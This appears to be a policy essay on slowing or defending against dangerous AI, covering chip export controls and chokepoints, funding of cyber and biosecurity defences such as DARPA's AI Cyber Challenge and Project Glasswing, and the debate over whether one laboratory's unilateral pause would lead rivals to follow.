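Huang and other critics argue that the controls created the competitors they were meant to hold back. Chinese chipmakers have rushed to become self-sufficient since the United States first cut Huawei off from some technology in 2019. Analysts told ABC News that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were, by some measures, roughly comparable to the H200. He Hui, of the research firm Omdia, said that China now believed in its ability to supply itself. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but Nvidia's failure to win the market back after its reprieve supports his argument and shows that lifting a control does not always undo its effects.

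Those who think the controls worked can point out that in June 2026 Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, despite smuggling and much higher domestic production. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek trained its best-known model on Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so its success in the months after Liang's remark does not prove that the controls failed, although it is sometimes taken as proof. The comparison with the H200 is also less impressive than it sounds, because by late 2026 Nvidia was already shipping its Vera Rubin computers, which are two generations newer.

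Neither argument establishes what would have happened without the controls. China had been subsidising its chip industry heavily since 2014, so it would have tried to replace American chips anyway. But Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, and without the controls Huawei would have found it much harder to sell them its early chips. The controls probably reduced China's computing power at first but strengthened its chip industry in the longer term.

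The balance between the two effects changes over time. Suppose that without export controls a country would get 100 units of computing power in the first year and 50 per cent more each year after that. Controls cut the first year's supply to 40 units, but domestic production then increases supply by 80 per cent a year.

| Year | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
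| 3 | 225 | 130 |
| 6 | 759 | 756 |
| 8 | 1,709 | 2,449 |

With the control, the country gets fewer chips each year than it would have without it until the sixth year, when the two supplies are almost equal. Its cumulative supply becomes larger only in the eighth year. In this example, the control would help against a danger that arrives in year three but worsen one that arrives in year ten. If domestic supply grew by 60 per cent a year instead of 80, the annual supplies would take about 14 years to become equal. Much of the dispute about chips therefore depends on how soon people expect dangerous AI and how fast Chinese factories can expand without the best machines.

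The gap between American and Chinese models cannot settle the dispute either, because Chinese developers also learn from American models and use their chips more efficiently. Better evidence would be the total computing power Chinese developers use, including what they rent abroad, together with their chip orders from before the controls.

### How a chokepoint changes who must agree

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that one country, or a small group of countries, can cut off everyone else. A control on chips needs agreement only from the governments of countries that can supply the chips or the machines that make them. It can therefore slow AI developers against their will, whereas a pause among developers needs their consent.

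Withholding a good is still a weakest-link problem, since any one supplier can undermine it, but it involves far fewer suppliers. Suppose that each supplying country has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its control for five years, independently of the others. The chance that every control lasts five years is then 80 per cent with one supplier, 51 per cent with three, and about 1 per cent with 20. Strong encryption came from dozens of countries, while a single company makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

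Slowing a follower makes the leader's restraint more valuable, though it does not by itself delay the most advanced AI. In the earlier example with laboratories A, B and C, A's 12-month wait delayed the most advanced AI by only six months because B was close behind. If a chip control held B back by 12 months, A's wait would produce the full 12-month delay, whether or not B agreed.

A control between countries lengthens catch-up time in the same way. In the earlier example of a follower 60 units behind a halted leader, a chip control that halved the follower's own research speed would raise its catch-up time from 12 months to about 16.5 months. A government that wants its laboratories to pause could therefore use a control to allow a longer pause.

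The countries that control the chipmaking machines could slow frontier AI development directly by limiting how many advanced chips anyone could buy, including their own companies. A few governments would have to agree, rather than every AI developer in the world. So far they have instead used this control to keep chips away from China while American companies buy as many as they can.

### What makes a chokepoint last

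A chokepoint lasts longest when the product is hard to copy even for someone who knows how it works. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published algorithms, but extreme ultraviolet machines are much harder to reproduce. ASML spent about two decades and more than €6 billion developing them, and each has over 100,000 parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers, some of whom had worked for ASML, had built a prototype of one. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. So even this chokepoint may last only a few more years.

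Inspectors must also be able to track the product. ASML sells about 50 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, each roughly the size of a bus, and its engineers help keep them running. Smugglers can hide AI chips in ordinary cargo, and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad. Controls on machines should therefore be harder to evade than controls on chips.

Buyers can sometimes make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If a Chinese chip does a third as much work as an American one, a data centre needs at least three times as many, and more electricity. Huawei has built large clusters of thousands of its chips. This works only if its suppliers can make enough of them, which is another reason the chipmaking machines matter more than any single chip.

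The seller has to stay ahead too, which is easier if it has plenty of other customers. Satellite makers lost sales in a market with only a few dozen orders a year. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales during a boom, and its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, nearly six times what it had earned from Chinese customers in the whole previous financial year. It could hardly have spent much more on research if Chinese customers had kept buying. If demand elsewhere fell, losing those sales would hurt Nvidia more, and it would have a stronger case for lifting the controls.

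One country can impose an export control alone, but it may not be able to keep it if the target can retaliate in kind. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exporting them, shortly after the United States extended its own export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

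Using a chokepoint also gives buyers a reason to find alternatives, so governments must decide when to use it. If the control in the earlier example began five years before AI became dangerous, the buyer's annual supply of computing power would have recovered by the time it mattered most. If the government waited until the danger was close, the buyer would have accumulated more American chips but had less reason to build its own industry. Waiting is also risky, because the buyer may develop substitutes anyway and the chokepoint may be gone before anyone uses it.

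## What one funder or laboratory can speed up, and where it needs others

Many organisations can pay for a defence, whereas few governments control a chokepoint. Before a defence protects anyone, researchers have to show that the idea works, engineers have to build a usable tool, and someone has to release it. People then have to adopt it, and someone has to maintain it as computers and threats change. One funder can often get a defence as far as release. Whether the funder can take it further depends on who has to use the defence and what they gain from it.

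### A contest for programs that repair software

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. It focused on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, because much of the world's infrastructure depends on it. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. There, their programs ran by themselves for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, most of which contained flaws the organisers had planted. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, because a patch saves developers more work.

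In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the programs found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. In the final, they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. The finalists spent a total of $359,000 on computing and models in the final, or about $152 for each successful task, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

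The prizes cost much more than the computing. DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of the seven semifinal winners, and the top three in the final shared another $8.5 million. A large foundation could afford the total of $22.5 million, which excludes the cost of running the contest. More than 100 organisations took part in some way, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of model credits for the final, but none of the participants had a veto. If one team had dropped out, the other six could still have produced a tool, whereas a single laboratory can end a pause by dropping out.

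All seven teams agreed to release their programs as open-source software, so DARPA took this defence from research to free release without needing anyone's permission. It probably brought such tools forward by months rather than years, since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at hacking, only eight months after the final. The contest's tools are much cheaper to run, though, and anyone can download them, including attackers and people who cannot get access to a restricted model.

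Adoption went well where the teams could do the work themselves. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA paid out $830,000 of that, or $10,000 per flaw.

It went much more slowly among the power companies, hospitals and other infrastructure operators that DARPA most wanted to help. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the third-placed team, Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own security staff were enough, and some wanted help but could not get permission. Many also run customised equipment, which makes patches hard to test. The best result came from the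 second-placed team, Trail of Bits, which worked with the US health department, healthcare providers and their suppliers to repair medical devices.

Upkeep became a problem within months, because the finalists had built their programs for the contest's cloud system, which then shut down. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven were largely unusable outside the original teams more than half a year after their release. The winning program, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not examine new software without its old environment. Chin and colleagues, some of whom work at the university that led the winning team, built a common system that runs on an ordinary local machine and moved Atlantis to it. Atlantis then found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight projects. One group was enough to rescue the tool, but nobody had planned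 for the work when DARPA awarded the prizes. A funder could avoid this by holding back part of the prize until an outsider has run the program.

### From a military research grant to a vaccine

A state can sometimes take a defence all the way to the people it protects. In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop medicines based on messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins. DARPA wanted a fast response to new diseases, whether natural or deliberate. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had learned to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. When Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus in January 2020, the institutes and Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. In a trial with about 30,000 people, the vaccine prevented 94 per cent of symptomatic cases.

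The American government also paid for the later stages. In 2020 it committed about $2.5 billion, roughly 100 times the original grant, to finish Moderna's vaccine and buy the first 100 million doses. A foundation that could easily have matched the grant could not have paid for the trials and the doses.

Even so, it is hard to say how much time the grant saved. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed a similar vaccine without it, and American regulators authorised theirs a week before Moderna's. The grant may not have made the first vaccine available any sooner, but it still mattered because doses were scarce and a second manufacturer meant that more people could be vaccinated early.

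A vaccine protects the person who receives it even if their neighbours refuse it. But a funder who pays to develop one cannot make sure it reaches everyone who wants it. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose of any Covid vaccine. The virus also kept changing, so manufacturers had to update the vaccines.

### Project Glasswing and its backlog

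Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was part of a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing*, promised up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models and $4 million in donations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to two open-source security programmes and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic could start the programme when it liked, but the announcement said that "No single organization can do this alone".

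The models found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. It reports the flaws it finds there to the people who maintain the code, and lists the reports in a public ledger that leaves out details that would help attackers.

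Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the totals from May, which can be compared with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Findings patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

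The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number of unpatched reports tripled. Between the two dates, there were between six and seven additional reports for every additional patch. The comparison is slightly unfair to the maintainers, because some of the November reports were only days old.

A widely quoted review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives a lower figure, counting only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and Anthropic had yet to report 193 more. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts and found that the 217 are among the 629 that Anthropic lists as patched. Anthropic's larger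 number is the better measure of repairs because it includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which gives it a reason to be hard on a competitor's claims, but on either count most reports had not led to a patch.

VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates had jumped from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and probably misread this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings.

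### Why maintainers fall behind

People have to check each reported vulnerability before anyone fixes it. Anthropic pays six security firms to do this. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged in October that a shortage of people to validate findings was slowing the programme. Most confirmed findings were also still waiting to reach maintainers, who had received only 1,862 of the reviewed findings.

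Maintainers received the other 3,225 reports without an outside check, often because they had asked for everything at once. This leaves the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen did not describe security flaws, six described minor ones, and nine were still awaiting a decision. If other projects had similar results, a good part of the backlog would need no patch, but someone would still have to read those reports.

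Many maintainers are volunteers. Some told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and a few asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that at the time used a weaker model than Mythos Preview, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but a company can also order its staff to fix them and benefits directly when they do.

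Anthropic's first offer did not suit maintainers' needs very well. It promised 25 times as much in model credits as in donations, although maintainers already had more findings than they had time to deal with. In August the company added a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The Linux Foundation separately raised $12.5 million from several organisations to help maintainers sort and fix what AI tools find. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, warned in the foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. Money can pay an experienced maintainer to work full time, but training a new one who understands the code takes much longer.

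Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a free service for projects that want unchecked reports immediately. The service suits projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it will mostly help the projects that need it least. A tool that also writes and tests the patch, as the programs in DARPA's contest did, would save overloaded maintainers more time.

A released patch still protects only the people who install it. The developer can install it for software on phones and browsers that update themselves, but each owner of a hospital scanner or factory controller has to do it.

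### Varian's three kinds of effort

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian applied Hirshleifer's distinction to shared systems, whose reliability can depend on total effort, the weakest link or the best shot. Each participant decides how hard to work by weighing the effort against their own gain from a reliable system, and ignores what the others gain.

Suppose that the chance of a system working is

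P = 1 − e^(−F)

where F is the effort that counts. Three organisations value a working system at 20, 8 and 2, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. An organisation that values the system at v and expects no help stops when more effort would cost more than it gains, which happens at F = ln v.

| What counts | Who decides the outcome | F | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The organisation with most to gain | 3.0 | 95% |
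| Best shot | The organisation with most to gain, if it acts | 3.0 | 95% |
| Weakest link | The organisation with least to gain | 0.7 | 50% |

In the total-effort case, the other two organisations do nothing because the first has already done more than they would have. In the best-shot case, the first may hold back if it expects the second to do the work, and the chance then falls to 87.5 per cent. In the weakest-link case, the first two gain nothing by working harder than the third.

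A funder should therefore help different organisations in different cases. If reliability depends on the weakest link, halving the first organisation's costs achieves nothing, but halving those of the third, which is the weakest, raises the chance from 50 to 75 per cent. One funder can do that alone if it knows which organisation is the weakest link and can afford to pay it, which is easy with three organisations but much harder with thousands.

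Inventing a way to find flaws is a best-shot problem. Searching for them depends more on total effort, because each additional search may find something new. Repairing them is closer to a weakest-link problem when an attacker can enter a whole network through one bad component. The maintainer of that component may gain little from the repair, while thousands of companies that use it for free gain a lot, so the maintainer is in much the same position as the third organisation. Paying the maintainer may do more good than another scan.

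### DNA orders and the providers that do not screen

Biologists buy made-to-order DNA from companies, and some make it themselves with benchtop machines. Screening means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. One funder can develop screening software and give it away. The non-profits SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science already offer free screening tools.

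A free screening tool does not stop a customer with bad intentions who can go to a company that has not adopted it. Suppose eight of ten equally large companies screen orders, and each of the eight stops 90 per cent of the dangerous ones it receives. If customers choose a company at random, screening stops 72 per cent of all dangerous orders. If they know which two companies don't screen and order from those, it stops none. If a ninth company starts to screen, the share stopped rises to 81 per cent when customers choose at random, but stays at zero when they know which company doesn't screen.

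This explains a surprising goal in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the strategy of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and wants bad actors to be unable to tell which providers might let an order through. In Varian's terms, that uncertainty turns a weakest-link problem into something closer to a total-effort one, where each additional provider that screens adds some protection.

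Unpatched software mainly endangers the people who use it and those connected to them, so a hospital that installs a patch is safer even if another hospital does not. A company that screens its orders, by contrast, is hardly safer itself, and it pays for the checks and may lose customers who dislike the delay. Screening works by denying people something dangerous, so adopting it raises the same coordination problem as restraint, even though it counts as a protective technology.

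Governments can make up for the weak incentive. On 5 November 2026 the United States published a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved providers, which must check customers and screen orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that this was previously voluntary and that the government will phase the policy in over 340 days. The policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use or buyers without federal funding, and it applies only in the United States. It also gives much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology without enough funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend screening to other buyers and already has draft legislation to do so.

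One large buyer may still change the behaviour of companies it cannot regulate. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, because foreign companies want access to the American market. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the journal *Science* that he hoped companies would screen all their customers, according to 王. That would be simpler than running two procedures. But a provider that sells nothing to American researchers has no such reason to change, and a malicious customer would look for that kind of provider.

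### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Critics of the asymmetry point out that a laboratory can speed up a danger while working on a defence. The best-known case began in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people find hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, a program learned to predict their choices, and the AI system trained to score well with that program. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

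OpenAI later used this approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times as large that lacked this training. The method then helped make ChatGPT useful enough to set off a commercial race. Every leading laboratory adopted it, but largely because it improved their products. An alignment method that makes a model slower or less helpful would spread less easily, so the methods that one laboratory can get others to adopt tend also to advance capabilities.

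Christiano replied in 2023 that the effect on the overall pace of AI had been small. He argued that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, would have worked nearly as well, and that companies had strong reasons to develop them. This is plausible, given the method's obvious commercial value. But if companies would have developed something similar anyway, the researchers also deserve less credit for making the safety benefit arrive sooner.

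Whether such a project is worthwhile depends on how far it moves both dates. Suppose a danger will arrive in month 24 and the defence against it in month 30. A project that brings the defence forward by five months and the danger by two leaves three months without protection instead of six, but the danger then arrives in month 22, which leaves two months less to prepare every other defence. If the project brought both dates forward by five months, the gap would still be six months and there would be five months less to prepare the other defences.

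Project Glasswing is an awkward case because the defenders' advantage came from an advance at the frontier that also created much of the danger. Anthropic did not train a special model for defence, and it describes Mythos Preview's skill in security as a direct result of its general ability. DARPA's contest raises less concern, because the teams mostly used models that companies already sold. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models and still came second. A funder who worries about spillovers can choose work of this kind, or pay for patching and for monitoring systems that are already in use.

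### What defence costs a laboratory

A laboratory that spends money on defence has less to spend on its next model. If rivals benefit from the defence without paying for it, each may wait for another to act. Suppose two laboratories can each spend 4 units on a shared defence, and each contribution is worth 3 units to each laboratory. A laboratory that contributes alone loses 1. If both contribute, each gains 2, but either could gain 3 by leaving the work to the other. So neither contributes, although either could do so without permission. In this example, the defence is as much a collective action problem as a pause is.

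So far the amounts have been small compared with what the laboratories spend on AI. The credits, donations and open-source fund Anthropic announced in 2026 total at most $139 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the $81 billion it raised by selling shares. The credits also cost Anthropic less than customers would have paid for them. Withholding Mythos Preview from other customers probably cost it more. Some defensive work makes money, since Anthropic sells Claude Security and Theori sells its contest program to businesses.

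If Anthropic devoted $200 billion of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments to safety research, a rival that did not follow could train considerably stronger models. A laboratory would therefore have good reason to ask for a common rule before making a commitment that large.

An outside funder can sometimes solve the smaller version of the problem. If it pays each laboratory in the example 1.5 units to contribute, each gains 0.5 units by contributing, whatever the other does. The funder spends 3 units and gets two contributions that cost 8 in total. This works for prizes, audits or a shared security team. No foundation could afford to do the same for $200 billion of computing, but a government could require every laboratory in its territory to contribute.

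### Threats that favour the attacker

In some contests, an attacker can always add to the threat more cheaply than a defender can respond. Missile defence is the standard example. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said that the United States should deploy a shield only if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a decoy that uses it up costs $2 million, an attacker who spends $100 million on decoys can force the defender to spend $500 million on interceptors. A funder could therefore develop a better interceptor on its own and still make no lasting difference.

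Defenders also have to prepare for many threats, while an attacker can choose one that defenders have neglected. Suppose there are ten possible weapons and excellent defences against nine. The defences work 90 per cent of the time if attackers choose at random, but if attackers can find out which weapon lacks a defence, the other nine defences may only lead them to use that one. This is a serious problem if advanced AI makes several very destructive weapons cheap, since a single failure could be irreversible.

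Some defences work without anyone having to guess which threat will come. Better ventilation and protective masks work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, and each building or hospital that adopts them gets some protection even if others don't. In software, defenders can scan a program before they release it, and one good patch can protect every copy. If both sides have equally good tools, the defender may find most of the flaws an attacker would find. The main weakness is the delay between finding a flaw and installing the patch, which grows when maintainers have a backlog of reports.

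If a danger has no adequate defence, faster defensive research cannot replace restraint. Protection then depends on stopping people from obtaining the means to cause harm, by limiting access to the most capable models or by controlling dangerous materials. A funder can still help by paying for screening tools, inspection methods or research into which threats have no defence, but the limits and controls would require many others to take part.

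### How many actors each stage needs

The table assumes that the research succeeds and that someone can pay for it.

| Defence | Research and working tool | Release | Adoption | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to a company's own software | One company | One company | The company, and customers whose software does not update itself | One company |
| Tools that find flaws in open-source software | One funder | One funder | Each project's maintainers, then everyone who installs the patch | One team |
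| Screening of DNA orders | One funder | One funder | Nearly every provider, or a buyer large enough to insist | One group for the tool, and every provider for the checks |
| Vaccine against a new disease | One state, with companies and scientists it pays | Regulators and at least one manufacturer | Each recipient, with some protection from every dose | One manufacturer, if the pathogen changes |
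| Ventilation and masks | One funder | One manufacturer | Each building or user, with some protection from each | Each building or user |
| Alignment method | One laboratory or funder | One laboratory or funder | Every developer whose model could cause the harm | Every such developer, as models change |

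## Whether one actor's restraint brings others along

A laboratory cannot order its rivals to adopt an alignment method or stop training new models, but it can go first and see whether they follow. If they do, one laboratory's decision achieves what seemed to need an agreement, and the unilateral feasibility asymmetry is weaker than it looks.

### An early case for slowing down

In December 2022, the AI researcher Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it without examining it properly. She pointed out that countries often leave valuable technologies alone. Hardly anyone tries to make heritable changes to human genes, although any country might gain by doing so and no explicit agreement binds them all. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s,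 while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year.

Grace also doubted that AI development is an arms race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if advanced AI would destroy its makers along with everyone else, nobody gains by building it first. A developer that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop, so its rivals would only have to convince it of the danger, which is easier than persuading it to make a sacrifice.

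Companies could expect to earn far less in her examples than they can from AI, and AI developers disagree about how dangerous their work is. So the argument depends on how the risk compares with the profit from going faster.

### When rivals have a selfish reason to hold back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh make that comparison for two companies. Unlike the laboratories in Gan's model, the companies watch each other and can change speed at any moment, choosing anything from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster becomes possible only when the more capable company goes beyond what safety knowledge covers, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing in this model means advancing at speed g.

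Company i earns profit at the rate

profit = e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The effective hazard, h, is the constant rate of disaster that would hurt the companies as much as the changing risk they would face in a race. The table shows which outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither company could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

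| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| h between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both companies get if they both race instead of both pacing. The upper limit is the profit growth that a company gives up by pacing while its rival races. Suppose these are 10 and 25 percentage points a year. If the risk of disaster is below about 10 per cent a year, both companies race. If it is above about 25 per cent, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

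Between the limits, both companies would prefer to pace, but they can still end up racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead expects a payoff of 0.345 if both companies race. If it slows until its rival draws level and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.340, or 1.5 per cent less. If the rival also starts pacing once it draws level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, or 7 per cent more. So the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival will join it. But even a rival that intends to pace will race until it catches up, so the leader cannot tell whether its rival will join it until it has lost its lead.

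Real companies may well be in the racing region. If AI researchers' median estimate of 5 to 10 per cent were spread over five years, the risk would be only 1 or 2 per cent a year, and fast-growing companies would probably lose more than that by slowing down. But the model counts only lost profits. A chief executive who also cares about the people a disaster would kill has a reason to slow down at a lower level of risk.

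Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both limits, from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. In Gan's model, better safety research encouraged the laboratories to go faster because it made racing less dangerous. Here, faster safety research also lets a careful company advance more quickly and so give up less growth, which outweighs that encouragement. This may give a funder who wants restraint another reason to pay for safety research.

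Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose both companies have agreed to go at half speed, but each can see the other's new models only after six months. A company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Between the two limits, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6, the longest delay it can survive is 0.09 units of time. If the hazard is 0.9, the longest delay is 0.61, about seven times as long. Above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay, but a race is also always possible when there is a delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

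### The argument over stopping alone

In late 2026 a public argument broke out over whether worried companies should stop unilaterally. The writer Scott Alexander opposed the idea in his essay *Against SURA*, where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition in full. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously should stop even if they expect the race to continue, their like-minded employees should quit even if they work on safety, and like-minded countries should restrict AI even if others carry on.

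Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a mutual pause that includes governments. He doubts it will happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes Plan C as one in which the careful companies first widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They work on making one system safe during the pause and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Alexander objects that SURA would ruin this plan by removing the careful companies from the lead, and that it would make a global pause less likely.

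Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one frontier laboratory announce that it has stopped its capability research, or at least its frontier training runs. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, and move people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If its rivals did not stop, it would resume training. This is a conditional pause, one that starts or continues only if other developers also pause.

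Irving's version reduces several of the drawbacks of a pause. Researchers would still have work, customers would still get better products, and the laboratory would lose only part of its lead if the attempt failed. The laboratory would still have to decide when the attempt had failed, which is hard if a rival keeps promising to join next month. A fixed time limit, such as eight weeks, would help, with an extension only if another laboratory had actually stopped by then.

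Irving disagrees with people who think it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause first. He argues that a company that made this promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Fudenberg and Koh's example supports him, because in it a cooperative rival and a reckless one behave identically until they catch up.

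Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may fail and that much would then depend on how the companies behave, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm can help both plans, and that only extreme forms of SURA would clearly damage Plan C. He also puts the burden of proof on the companies, because he thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

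Buterin objects to the principle behind Plan C. He wants people to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and Plan C fails that test because every developer can believe it is the careful one. A Chinese company that reasoned as Alexander does would race too. In practice, a company that says it must win for everyone's sake also gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

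Alexander replied that he also prefers bargaining, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denied that the better side should then give up. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says that people can believe war is evil without asking Ukraine to surrender. Pace compares the careful companies to a militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, then restore democracy. In this analogy, a government that had defeated the cartels would arrest the militia too. Alexander assumes the race will happen with or without the careful companies, while Pace treats joining it as wrong in itself.

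In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) applies a plan like Irving's to countries. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

| Proposal | Who stops first | What happens if others carry on |
|---|---|---|
| SURA | Any worried company or country | It stays stopped |
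| Irving's limited pause | One frontier laboratory | It resumes training |
| Lifland's plan | The United States | It resumes as slowly as it can without losing to China |
| Alexander's first choice | Governments and companies together | The most careful companies try to pause among themselves |

### Facts that would help settle it

Much of this argument is about facts, above all whether rivals would follow an actor that held back, and there is little evidence from the AI industry. In March 2023 an open letter called on all laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. No leading laboratory did, so the episode doesn't show how the others would have reacted if one had paused.

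Arms control offers better evidence, but it is mixed. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests, though they had already agreed to hold talks when he spoke. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, having given up only 18 months of tests.

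A country can appear to follow another's restraint while secretly doing the opposite, as happened with biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspections, so the Americans could not be sure whether the Soviet Union was complying.

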